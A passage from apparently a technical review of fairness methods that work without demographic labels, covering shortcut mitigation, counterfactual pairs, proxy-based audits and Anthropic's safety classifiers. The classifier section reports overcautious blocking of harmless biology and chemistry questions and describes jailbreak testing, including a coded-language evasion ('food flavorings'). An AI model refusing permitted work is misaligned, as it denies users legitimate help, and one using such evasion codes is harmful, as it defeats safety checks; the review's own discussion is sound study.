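| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL performs well in world A, the standard version of this benchmark, but fails in world B because it assumes that the easier feature, colour, is the spurious one. JTT similarly assumes that a briefly trained model's mistakes are evidence of an unwanted shortcut. This is true for Waterbirds, but nothing in the data guarantees it. Likewise, an employer's records cannot establish that a hiring model may use work experience but not hair length.

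Extra information can distinguish the two worlds without group labels. Suppose each picture has a time stamp, and source 1 supplied the morning pictures. In world A, colour matches the label in 80% of the morning pictures and 90% of the afternoon ones, while shape matches it in 75% of both. In world B, only shape's match rate changes. Lin and colleagues suggest using time, location or other metadata in this way.

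Their method learns how to split the examples into *K* environments using only this auxiliary information. It penalises the main model by

Σₖ (loss of the shared classifier in environment *k* − loss of a classifier fitted to environment *k*)

The penalty is large if the model uses a feature whose meaning changes between environments. Training chooses the split that maximizes the penalty and a representation that keeps it small. The auxiliary information has to separate conditions between which the spurious relation changes but the legitimate one does not. Splitting the pictures by coin flip would leave shape at 75% and colour at 85% in both halves, so it would not show which relation is spurious.

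### Comparing methods with and without group labels

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four tasks: predicting public health coverage, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission for diabetes. The protected attribute was sex. Two of the classifiers had no fairness constraint, seven treated the sex labels as correct, and three allowed for errors in the labels. The other two, DRO and ARL, used no sex labels. The researchers ran each classifier ten times on the original data and ten times at each of nine noise levels, with 10% to 90% of the sex labels flipped at random.

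ARL was one of four classifiers recommended for consistently good results. DRO's accuracy was unstable on two datasets. Two of the three noise-tolerant methods were inaccurate, while two of the classifiers that treated the labels as correct did well even when the labels were noisy. A developer with imperfect proxy labels may therefore not need a specialised method, at least when the errors are random.

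The evidence for ARL is weaker than the recommendation suggests. ARL gave unstable results for health coverage and left a gap between men and women for employment. Its results were stable and fair on the law school and diabetes data, but classifiers with no fairness constraint were already roughly fair there. The fairness measure also averages the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates without taking absolute values, so opposite gaps cancel. If women had a true-positive rate 10 points lower than men's and a false-positive rate 10 points higher, the measure would be zero.

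Ghosh and colleagues conclude that demographic labels are not always necessary for training. But they warn that developers still need some labels to find out whether ARL works in their own setting and to check that it keeps working after deployment.

### Labels hidden in the tuning

Many supposedly label-free methods use group labels to choose their settings. JTT with λ = 1 is ordinary training, so Liu and colleagues argue that JTT should do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough. Their argument holds only if the developer can measure worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels.

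Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model's settings, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. If 98% of the validation pictures of cows show them on grass, a model that relies on grass will recognise 98% of them. The settings with the best average accuracy therefore tend to be ones that leave the shortcut in place. Developers also often stop training when validation accuracy falls, which can happen temporarily while a network is unlearning a shortcut.

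The same researchers measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing settings by average accuracy. Their measure, the "price of unawareness", is the best worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best average accuracy. For JTT on Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36. Choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, no better than ordinary training, although another setting would have given about 60%.

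Arefin and colleagues report an even larger effect on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without group labels on the validation set.

| Method | With validation group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 47.7% |
| CVaR version of DRO | – | 36.1% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.5% | 40.6% |
| MaskTune | – | 78.0% |
| CoBalT, stopped by average accuracy | – | 81.1% |
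| CoBalT, stopped by worst group | 88.0% | 89.2%, using inferred groups |

Without the validation labels, JTT went from 34 points above ordinary training to 7 points below it. MaskTune, which retrains a model after hiding the parts of each image it relied on most, did much better, as did CoBalT, a method from Arefin and colleagues. CoBalT divides images into regions, clusters similar regions into concepts such as "trees" or "water", and samples the rarer combinations of concept and class more often. They suspect it helps less when concepts do not occupy separate parts of an image.

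Good results without validation labels may still depend partly on group labels if a developer copies published settings, because earlier researchers may have used group labels to choose them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore did not reuse settings from earlier papers. When they searched for MaskTune's settings themselves, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 37.0%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. They also used a smaller network and 15% of the training images, so the earlier use of group labels may not explain the whole difference from 78.0%.

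BLIND avoids this by using the strongest setting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. That rule probably explains why it lost accuracy on the biographies, where it scored 82.6%, just above 95% of the ordinary model's score (82.1%).

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), has no extra settings to choose. It records the loss on each example throughout training, splits each class into two clusters by loss history, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. TAB raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used true labels for training, reached 68.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. On both datasets, TAB's smaller clusters contained only about 41% of the pictures that break the shortcut.

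### Recovering groups from a trained model

A developer can also try to infer the groups from how a trained model makes its decisions, then pass those groups to a method that needs labels. Delzer and Bender tested this with spectral relevance analysis in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). The technique calculates which parts of the model's activity contributed to each decision and clusters images with similar patterns. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut.

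Delzer and Bender made the test hard on purpose. Most datasets had 800 training images, with eight from each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two from each. The analysis failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including both in which gender was the shortcut for predicting blond hair. Some of the successes required so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt whether someone who did not already know the shortcut could repeat them.

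Inferred labels usually worked worse than true ones. One correction method retrains a model to be less sensitive to the direction that represents the shortcut. On photographs of smiling people with a watermark as the shortcut, it raised average accuracy across groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with inferred ones. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, true labels raised the average from 72.5% to 79.8%, while inferred labels lowered it to 68.8%.

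Inferred labels occasionally beat true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable model selection. If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a developer with perfect labels cannot choose settings reliably.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the shortcut itself, without assigning images to groups. Their method, published in May 2026, works on a finished image classifier:

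1. Break the classifier's internal activity on small patches of images into about ten concepts for each class.
2. For each misclassified image, calculate a small change to the representation that would move the prediction towards the right answer.
3. Give a concept a high score if this change tends to add it when the classifier has missed a member of the class, and to remove it when the classifier has wrongly put an image in the class.
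4. Remove the high-scoring concepts from the representation whenever the classifier runs.

If a classifier misses a waterbird on land, for example, adding "sea" to the representation would correct the prediction. If it mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, removing "sea" would correct it. These corrections should change the waterbird features themselves less, because a waterbird already has them and a landbird lacks them.

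On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The researchers set the threshold for a high score by checking concepts against the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and a set of coloured digits, so the results are not completely label-free. Using the Waterbirds settings on CelebA without further tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right concepts.

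The concepts it removed on CelebA correlated only weakly with gender, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and none had a correlation above 0.4. The image patches suggest that they mostly represented the length and shape of people's hair. A developer who sees this in the patches still has to decide whether a classifier for blond hair should be allowed to use hair length.

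## Generating examples that cannot be collected

A developer that knows which attribute it wants to remove but has no labelled examples can ask a language model to write some. If it asks for a biography of a female surgeon, it already knows the subject's gender, and no real person has to disclose theirs. The label is correct as long as the model followed the instruction. Made-up text can often replace private or secret text, but some examples cannot legally be generated. British law, for instance, bans AI-generated abuse images as well as photographs.

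### Pairs that differ in one thing

Made-up examples are especially useful in counterfactual pairs, two versions of a text that differ only in the guarded attribute. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes an early technique, counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps the gendered words in each training sentence and adds the result to the data. If the data contains "She is a surgeon", the technique adds "He is a surgeon", so surgeons are equally often male and female in the enlarged dataset. The developer needs a list of gendered words but no labels.

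Subtracting one twin's representation from the other's also gives an erasure direction. In the earlier example with points at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), where the first coordinate encodes the group, a skewed sample of trusted examples gave the tilted direction (4, 2). Pairs avoid this tilt even if every original text lies at (2, 1), because a perfect swap puts the twins at (−2, 1) and the difference is (4, 0).

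Another use for pairs is a consistency penalty, which punishes a classifier for treating twins differently. Training minimises

error + λ × average of |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|

where *g* is the classifier's score for a text and *x*′ is the twin of *x*. If a man's biography scores 1.4 for "surgeon" and the female version scores 0.9, that pair contributes 0.5. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) combines two such penalties. One compares each text with a counterfactual version, and the other compares it with a version in which neutral placeholders replace the identity words. Both act on the classifier's output, so its inner layers may still encode the attribute.

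Swapping gendered words leaves indirect clues to gender in place, as deleting them did in De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) instead changes a biography's representation, using LEACE and related methods, and turns the result back into text. This produces a twin of the biography that can differ from the original in any wording associated with gender. Classifiers trained on biographies without gender markers had a true-positive-rate gap of 11.2 points between men and women. Training on the original biographies plus their twins gave a smaller gap and did not reduce accuracy. LEACE needs gender labels, so the method gets more out of existing labels but still depends on them.

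*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) explicitly links pairs to erasure by deriving a class of erasers that each come with a matching rule for producing counterfactuals. Its implementation encourages that rule to move examples by a constant shift. In the four-point example, adding (−4, 0) to every member of one group produces the other. A constant shift does not work for every attribute. In the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one group and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other, no single shift turns one group into the other.

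### What else the swap changes

Every edit changes the wording as well as the attribute, and language models are sensitive to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The difference of about seven answers is no reason to think the model responds to gender in particular.

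For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the swap does. Rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers to one question, and rewording 60% changed 14%. The researchers then repeated a published study of medical triage using paraphrases of matching size. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to prompts for the smaller of two models, and none involved gender.

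These results don't prove that gender had no effect, because there were only 100 patient descriptions and some of the paraphrases may have altered the meaning. Yang and colleagues did find a gender effect when they applied the same approach to the *Bias in Bios* biographies. When they asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The scores typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so this shift rarely changed the answer.

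For erasure, random effects of wording cancel out over many pairs, as random label errors do, but systematic effects of wording do not. Suppose the second coordinate encodes warmth of tone, and a language model that writes the female version of a text also makes it warmer. The rewrite then moves (2, 1) to (−2, 2), and the difference is (4, −1). Removing that direction leaves the four original points at four different places on a line. A simple probe can then recover the group 75% of the time, and a more flexible one can recover it every time.

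Some attributes are also hard to change alone. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a language model to make the edits, and the prompt has to include instructions for "a gay man", which states both gender and sexual orientation. The correct edit for gender is "a gay woman". Many writers would put "a lesbian" instead, so the edited text is accurate but not quite typical of real data.

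*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, also controls for names. Its main comparison changes both gender and first name. A second changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which isolates gender but describes an unusual patient. A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name, to measure the effect of changing the name while keeping gender and race the same. The audit excludes pregnancy, prostate complaints and other sex-linked conditions from its pairs because the swapped patient would make no medical sense. This is sensible for an audit, but fitting an eraser to such pairs would leave out the texts in which gender and medical content are most closely linked.

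The way a text reveals an attribute can also change how much bias a test finds. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares moral dilemmas that state people's race and gender with versions that only give them culturally typical names. Most models showed less net bias with names. In hiring, more realistic prompts increased bias instead. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models that seemed fair in simple tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% once the prompt described the company's culture or said that hiring was selective. A developer therefore can't assume that artificial pairs overstate the bias a model would show in real use.

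### A nuclear classifier built without secrets or private chats

Generated text played a larger role in a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025 to detect users seeking help with nuclear weapons from its chatbot, Claude. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knows which questions should cause alarm, but much of that knowledge is classified, so it couldn't give Anthropic what it needed to label real conversations. Anthropic couldn't give the conversations to the NNSA to label either, because it has to protect its users' privacy.

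The work grew out of earlier tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment. After a year of such tests, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, whose staff turned the list into a classifier.

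To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the intended labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process. NNSA never had to explain why a prompt was dangerous, and it saw no user messages.

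The classifier does not change what Claude knows, so it does not help meet the knowledge constraint. Anyone who obtained the model without the classifier would have the same model as before it was added.

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Those figures reveal the mix of prompts. If *c* is the share that were concerning,

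accuracy = 0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − 0.052*c*

and setting this to 0.962 gives *c* = 0.73. Of 300 prompts, about 220 were therefore concerning, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and only about 80 were benign.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false flags are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *r* of benign prompts, the chance of seeing no false flags among 80 is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰. That chance is still 5% when *r* is 3.7%, so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 4%. Such a rate would matter because most real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 were concerning, the classifier would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 370 harmless ones.

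Anthropic also does not say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to guide its revisions. If it reused prompts, the scores are probably too high.

When Anthropic began running the classifier on a portion of real conversations, it produced false flags. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice, but acknowledged that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that generated prompts do not capture well.

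Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection in Wired in October 2025. She argued that if Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, the agency's failure to extract any would not show that its test questions were comprehensive. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work involves building protections against risks before they arise.

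Her objection is strong against any claim that the tests proved Claude safe, but weaker against the list of indicators, because NNSA's experts know what a weapons programme needs regardless of how Claude answers. Still, Anthropic measured the 94.8% on prompts it had generated from the agency's examples, so if those examples left out some route to a weapon, the test probably did too.

The labels also depend on the cooperation of a single agency, and no other organisation could easily take over its checking. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

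### Generating the data from written rules

Anthropic has used a similar approach more widely, with written rules in place of a government list. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They trained their classifiers as follows:

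1. Write a "constitution" that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
2. Have a language model without safety training write questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, using known jailbreaking techniques among others.
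4. Add harmless material from other sources, and train one classifier to check users' questions and another to check the model's answers as it writes them.

Using the same model to write both the harmful and the harmless answers is important. If a model wrote all the harmful text and people wrote all the harmless text, the classifier could score well by learning to recognise the model's style.

In more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break the first version, with prizes of up to $15,000, no participant submitted a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, generated more varied data and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a large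 set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry, where harmless and harmful requests look most alike.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the system needs. They replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This makes it harder for a user to agree on a code with the model, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". They then added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first classifier is a linear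 probe on Claude's representations.

| System | Extra compute, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

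The reduction in compute is clear, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1%. The evidence that this version is also the most secure is weaker. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in it. At the rate found for the two-stage system, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck.

The probe works only if Claude's representations indicate that a conversation is dangerous. Erasing the hazardous topic from those representations would satisfy the readout constraint but disable the probe. Removing the hazardous knowledge would not necessarily disable it, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text.

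In 2026 Anthropic had to rewrite the rules for a more capable model. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that such interventions had led some developers to look for ways to rely less on Claude. In August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had consulted experts, described the harmless uses in much more detail and updated the training data to match. The number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

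Most of the questions in that 85% were presumably harmless. The old classifier blocked them because its training data was deliberately very cautious about where to draw the line. The new one still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, even from legitimate researchers, because the rules treat those subjects as too easy to misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no detection rate.

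### Correcting the author's idea with real data

A generated example reflects what its author thinks the attribute looks like. A language model asked for a dangerous question tends to write an obvious one, and its harmless questions may be just as easy to recognise. Generating more examples reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't fix this problem. If Anthropic had tested its nuclear classifier on 3,000 benign prompts and found no false flags, it could have ruled out a false-flag rate above about 0.1% for prompts of that kind. The test would not have measured the rate for conversations about the Middle East unless someone had thought to include them.

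The problem is worse when one family of models generates both the examples and their labels. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) used Google's Gemini models to generate the dataset, the counterfactual twins and the relevance labels. Any bias those models have about who suits a job could therefore end up in the labels used to score other systems.

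Real data can correct part of this. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated conversations but set the thresholds on WildChat, a collection of real ones, typically so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. The exchange classifier refused only 0.038% of Claude's traffic, so refusal rates can differ by more than a factor of two even between two sets of real conversations. The researchers suggest that training data closer to real traffic would improve the classifiers further.

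This correction works much better for false flags than for misses. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so a developer can use the share that a classifier flags as a rough measure of its false flags, without labelling anything. Users who are wrongly refused also complain, as Fable 5's did. But someone who gets dangerous help in a conversation the classifier missed has no reason to report it, and the developer has no flag to review. To find misses, the developer has to rely on generated attacks and paid testers, who may overlook the same things as the people who wrote the rules.

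## Checking the result without the labels

A developer that has no labels still has to check whether its method worked. Published results are little help, because researchers scored nearly all of them with true labels that a real user, such as a lender that is not allowed to ask about race, would lack. Kenfack and colleagues guessed most people's groups during training but measured the remaining gaps with the recorded groups. Shao, Zhao and colleagues fitted H-SAL without anyone's country, then used people's countries to test it.

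Checking with the proxy labels instead can fail completely. In the earlier four-point example, the proxy's errors followed the content, so SAL removed a tilted direction and a probe with true labels could still recover the group. A probe trained and scored on the proxy labels gets exactly 50%. After erasure, the two points where the proxy is always right, one from each group, land on the same spot. At each of the other two spots, half the proxy labels are +1 and half are −1. No probe, however flexible, could beat chance on these labels, so the erasure would look perfect to the developer.

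Random proxy errors are less dangerous, but they make checking harder than training. Erasure and approval-rate constraints can still work when these errors shrink the measured gap, but an audit has to report the true gap. A proxy gap of 3 points means a true gap of 5 points if the error rates *u* and *v* add up to 0.4, and 15 if they add up to 0.8. The lender can't measure *u* and *v* directly without true labels.

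### Two estimates of the same gap

The CFPB used BISG, which guesses race from surname and address, to estimate racial disparities in a case against the car-loan lender Ally that ended in a $98 million settlement. Later studies of mortgages, where applicants state their race, found that using guessed race tends to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why.

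In a hypothetical example, two districts have 100 loan applicants each, and an auditor knows only where each applicant lives and the racial mix of each district.

| | Rich district, group a | Rich district, group b | Poor district, group a | Poor district, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Approved by first lender | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Approved by second lender | 70% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

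The first lender approves everyone in the rich district and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b. The true gap is 40 percentage points. A thresholded estimate assigns all 100 people in the rich district to group a and all 100 in the poor district to group b, which gives a gap of 100 points.

The weighted estimate counts each person partly in each group:

rate for a group = Σ (probability of membership × outcome) / Σ (probability of membership)

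where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Everyone in the rich district counts as 0.7 of a member of group a, and everyone in the poor district as 0.3. The rate for group a is then 70 out of 100, the rate for group b is 30 out of 100, and the estimated gap is 40 points, which is correct.

The second lender favours group b within each district. It approves 55% of group a and 45% of group b, so the true gap is 10 points. It approves 73 people in the rich district and 27 in the poor one, so the thresholded estimate of the gap is 46 points. The weighted estimates are 59.2% for group a and 40.8% for group b, a gap of 18.4 points.

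Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has a single source of error. For each group,

weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval within a district) / (group's share of the population)

The covariance in a district is the share of people who are both in the group and approved, minus the product of the two separate shares. For group a in the rich district this is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.73, or −0.021, and it is the same in the poor district. Dividing by group a's share of the population, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points. The error for group b is −4.2 points, and the difference between the two errors is the 8.4 points by which the estimate is too high.

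The weighted method understates the gap when a lender favours the advantaged group over the other group in the same district, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find. Suppose a third lender approves 80% of group a and 70% of group b in the rich district, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. The true gap is 30 points, but the weighted estimate is 21.6.

A test on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 used location as the only proxy. The thresholded method overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method underestimated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overestimate worse and left 63% of applicants in no group. For the second lender, both estimates were too high, so the true gap does not always lie between them.

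The weighted estimate is exact, in a large enough sample, if approval is unrelated to group among people with the same proxy values. A lender auditing its own model could guarantee this condition by predicting race from every input the model uses, since those inputs determine the decision. But the predicted probabilities would also have to be correct, and census tables don't give the racial mix for every combination of income, debt and credit history.

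### Reporting a range

An auditor without true labels can't know which of these lenders they are auditing. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that many different gaps usually fit the same data equally well, and that more data of the same kind would not narrow them to one. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. The paper recommends reporting the whole range of gaps consistent with the data, known as the partial identification set.

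Simple counting gives the range for the second lender. The rich district has 70 members of group a, 30 members of group b and 73 approvals. At most 30 of those approvals went to group b, so group a received between 43 and 70. In the poor district, group a received between 0 and 27 of the 27 approvals. Across both districts, group a therefore received between 43 and 97 approvals for its 100 applicants, and group b received the rest of the 100 approvals. The gap could be anywhere from −14 to +94 points, so we can't tell from the data which group the lender approves more often.

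For the first lender, the same counting gives exactly 40 points, because the district determines the decision. Kallus and colleagues show that the range also shrinks to one value if the proxy predicts everyone's group perfectly, or if the auditor assumes group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values. They think this assumption is often unrealistic, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture every link between race and a loan decision.

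The ranges were wide on real mortgages too. In a sample of 14,903 applications, with county, income or both as proxies, every range for the gap between one racial group and the rest contained the true value, but none excluded a gap of zero. The public data has no surnames, and adding them would probably have narrowed the ranges. In a second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race very well and the ranges were much narrower.

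*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calculates such ranges from two separate datasets that share a variable. A bank might know its customers' savings and occupations, while a census gives the ethnic mix of each occupation. If each of the three variables has two values, there are eight combinations with unknown probabilities, and the two datasets supply six equations, leaving two free numbers. The method tries 100 values of each, keeps every pair that gives valid probabilities, and calculates the gap for each.

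In 25,000 simulations the range always contained the true gap, but its average width was 57 percentage points. The researchers also suggest estimating the gap as the average of the possible gaps. Across all the simulations, this estimate was too high about as often as too low, but its errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so it would be a poor guide for any one bank.

A range can still settle a question if all of it falls on one side of a legal threshold. American employment regulators treat a success rate below 80% of another group's as possible evidence of discrimination. For a classifier that Ramineni and colleagues tested on the Adult census data, every possible ratio was below 80%. The tests of the method covered only three two-valued variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

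### Using three proxies to correct each other

Better proxies give narrower ranges, but Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a proxy works in an audit. They used seven gender classifiers to audit an income classifier whose true-positive rates for men and women differed by 11.5 points. The least accurate gender classifier, at 82.7%, gave the best estimate, 12.0 points, while another that was 83.8% accurate gave 20.5 points. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the proxy's mistakes are related to the income classifier's, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

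Zhu and colleagues instead estimate the proxies' error rates and correct for them. On COMPAS, the surname proxy that hid most of the true gap also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although decision trees were fairer.

Their correction uses how often three proxies agree with one another. Suppose two groups are the same size and each proxy is equally accurate for both. Each proxy has a score *m*, which is twice its accuracy minus one, so a perfect proxy scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. If the proxies make their mistakes independently, two proxies with scores *m*₁ and *m*₂ agree on a fraction (1 + *m*₁*m*₂)/2 of people.

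Say the three agreement rates are 62%, 56% and 54%. Then

*m*₁*m*₂ = 0.24, *m*₁*m*₃ = 0.12, *m*₂*m*₃ = 0.08

and therefore

*m*₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36.

The first proxy has a score of 0.6, which means it is right 80% of the time. The developer can work this out without any true labels. If the proxy's errors are also unrelated to the decisions, the gap measured with it is 0.6 times the true gap, so the developer divides the measured gap by 0.6 to get the true one. Two proxies would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

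The full method does not need groups of equal size or equal accuracy for both. It counts how often each pattern of three guesses occurs and solves for the group sizes and error rates. It can do this separately for each decision, such as approved and rejected applicants, which lets a proxy's errors depend on the decision. The theory requires two things of the proxies:

- Each must carry real information about the group. With two groups, this means doing better than random guessing.
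- Their guesses must be independent of one another among people of the same true group, with the same error rates.

The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true gap in rates of positive predictions on COMPAS, as a percentage of that gap, across seven models. The true gap was about 0.2.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Proxy labels without correction | 41% to 51% |
| Weighted by proxy probability | 58% to 67% |
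| Three proxies, one set of error rates for everyone | 11% to 31% |
| Three proxies, separate error rates for each decision | 15% to 45% |

The correction helped, but it didn't recover the true gap. All three proxies guessed race from names, so an unusual name could mislead all of them at once. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rates and make the proxies look more accurate than they are. In the extreme case, three copies of one bad proxy would always agree, and the formula would give each a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues suggest using proxies trained on different data sources, such as one based on names and another on addresses.

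This result is consistent with the proof that the gap is unidentified, because Kallus and colleagues assume nothing about how a proxy's errors arise. Zhu and colleagues narrow the range to a single number by assuming that three sets of errors are independent. That assumption is hard to check. With two groups, three proxies produce eight patterns of guesses, whose frequencies give seven independent equations for seven unknowns, which leaves little information for detecting a violation. A fourth proxy would give 15 equations for nine unknowns, so a poor fit would suggest that the errors are not independent.

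Awasthi and colleagues give a short proof that measuring the gap between groups requires some information linking group to outcome. Suppose a classifier recognises some qualified applicants and misses others. In one case, the recognised and missed applicants contain the same mix of groups. In another, everyone it recognises belongs to group a and everyone it misses belongs to group b. The gap in true-positive rates is zero in the first case and 100 points in the second, but the inputs, the correct answers and the proxy's guesses can be identical in both.

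### Getting a few real labels

A small number of true labels can provide that link, and combining them with a proxy can work better than using either alone. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on data about 2,883 English and German footballers. Their classifier predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and its true-positive rates for the two nationalities differed by 14 points on average. A network that predicted nationality from names was wrong a quarter of the time.

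The estimated gap was off by an average of 8.3 points with the proxy alone and 8.4 points with 100 true labels alone. Using the 100 labels to estimate the proxy's error rates and correct its estimate reduced the average error to 5.4 points. The same correction with 250 labels reduced it to 4.6 points.

Names suit this correction because, among players of one nationality with similar wages, a name has little to do with age or skill. On the Adult data, where the proxy's errors depended on the content, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. The researchers then asked for the true gender of the people the proxy was least certain about, and estimated how its errors varied with the classifier's predictions. This needed far fewer labels than choosing people at random.

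The simplest lawful source of labels is a voluntary survey. An American lender can run one as a self-test, and a European company can ask for explicit consent. LinkedIn has such a survey, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of its American members have answered it. The researchers tried to correct statistically for who chose to answer. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but their size was hard to calibrate, and every new AI system would have needed its own correction.

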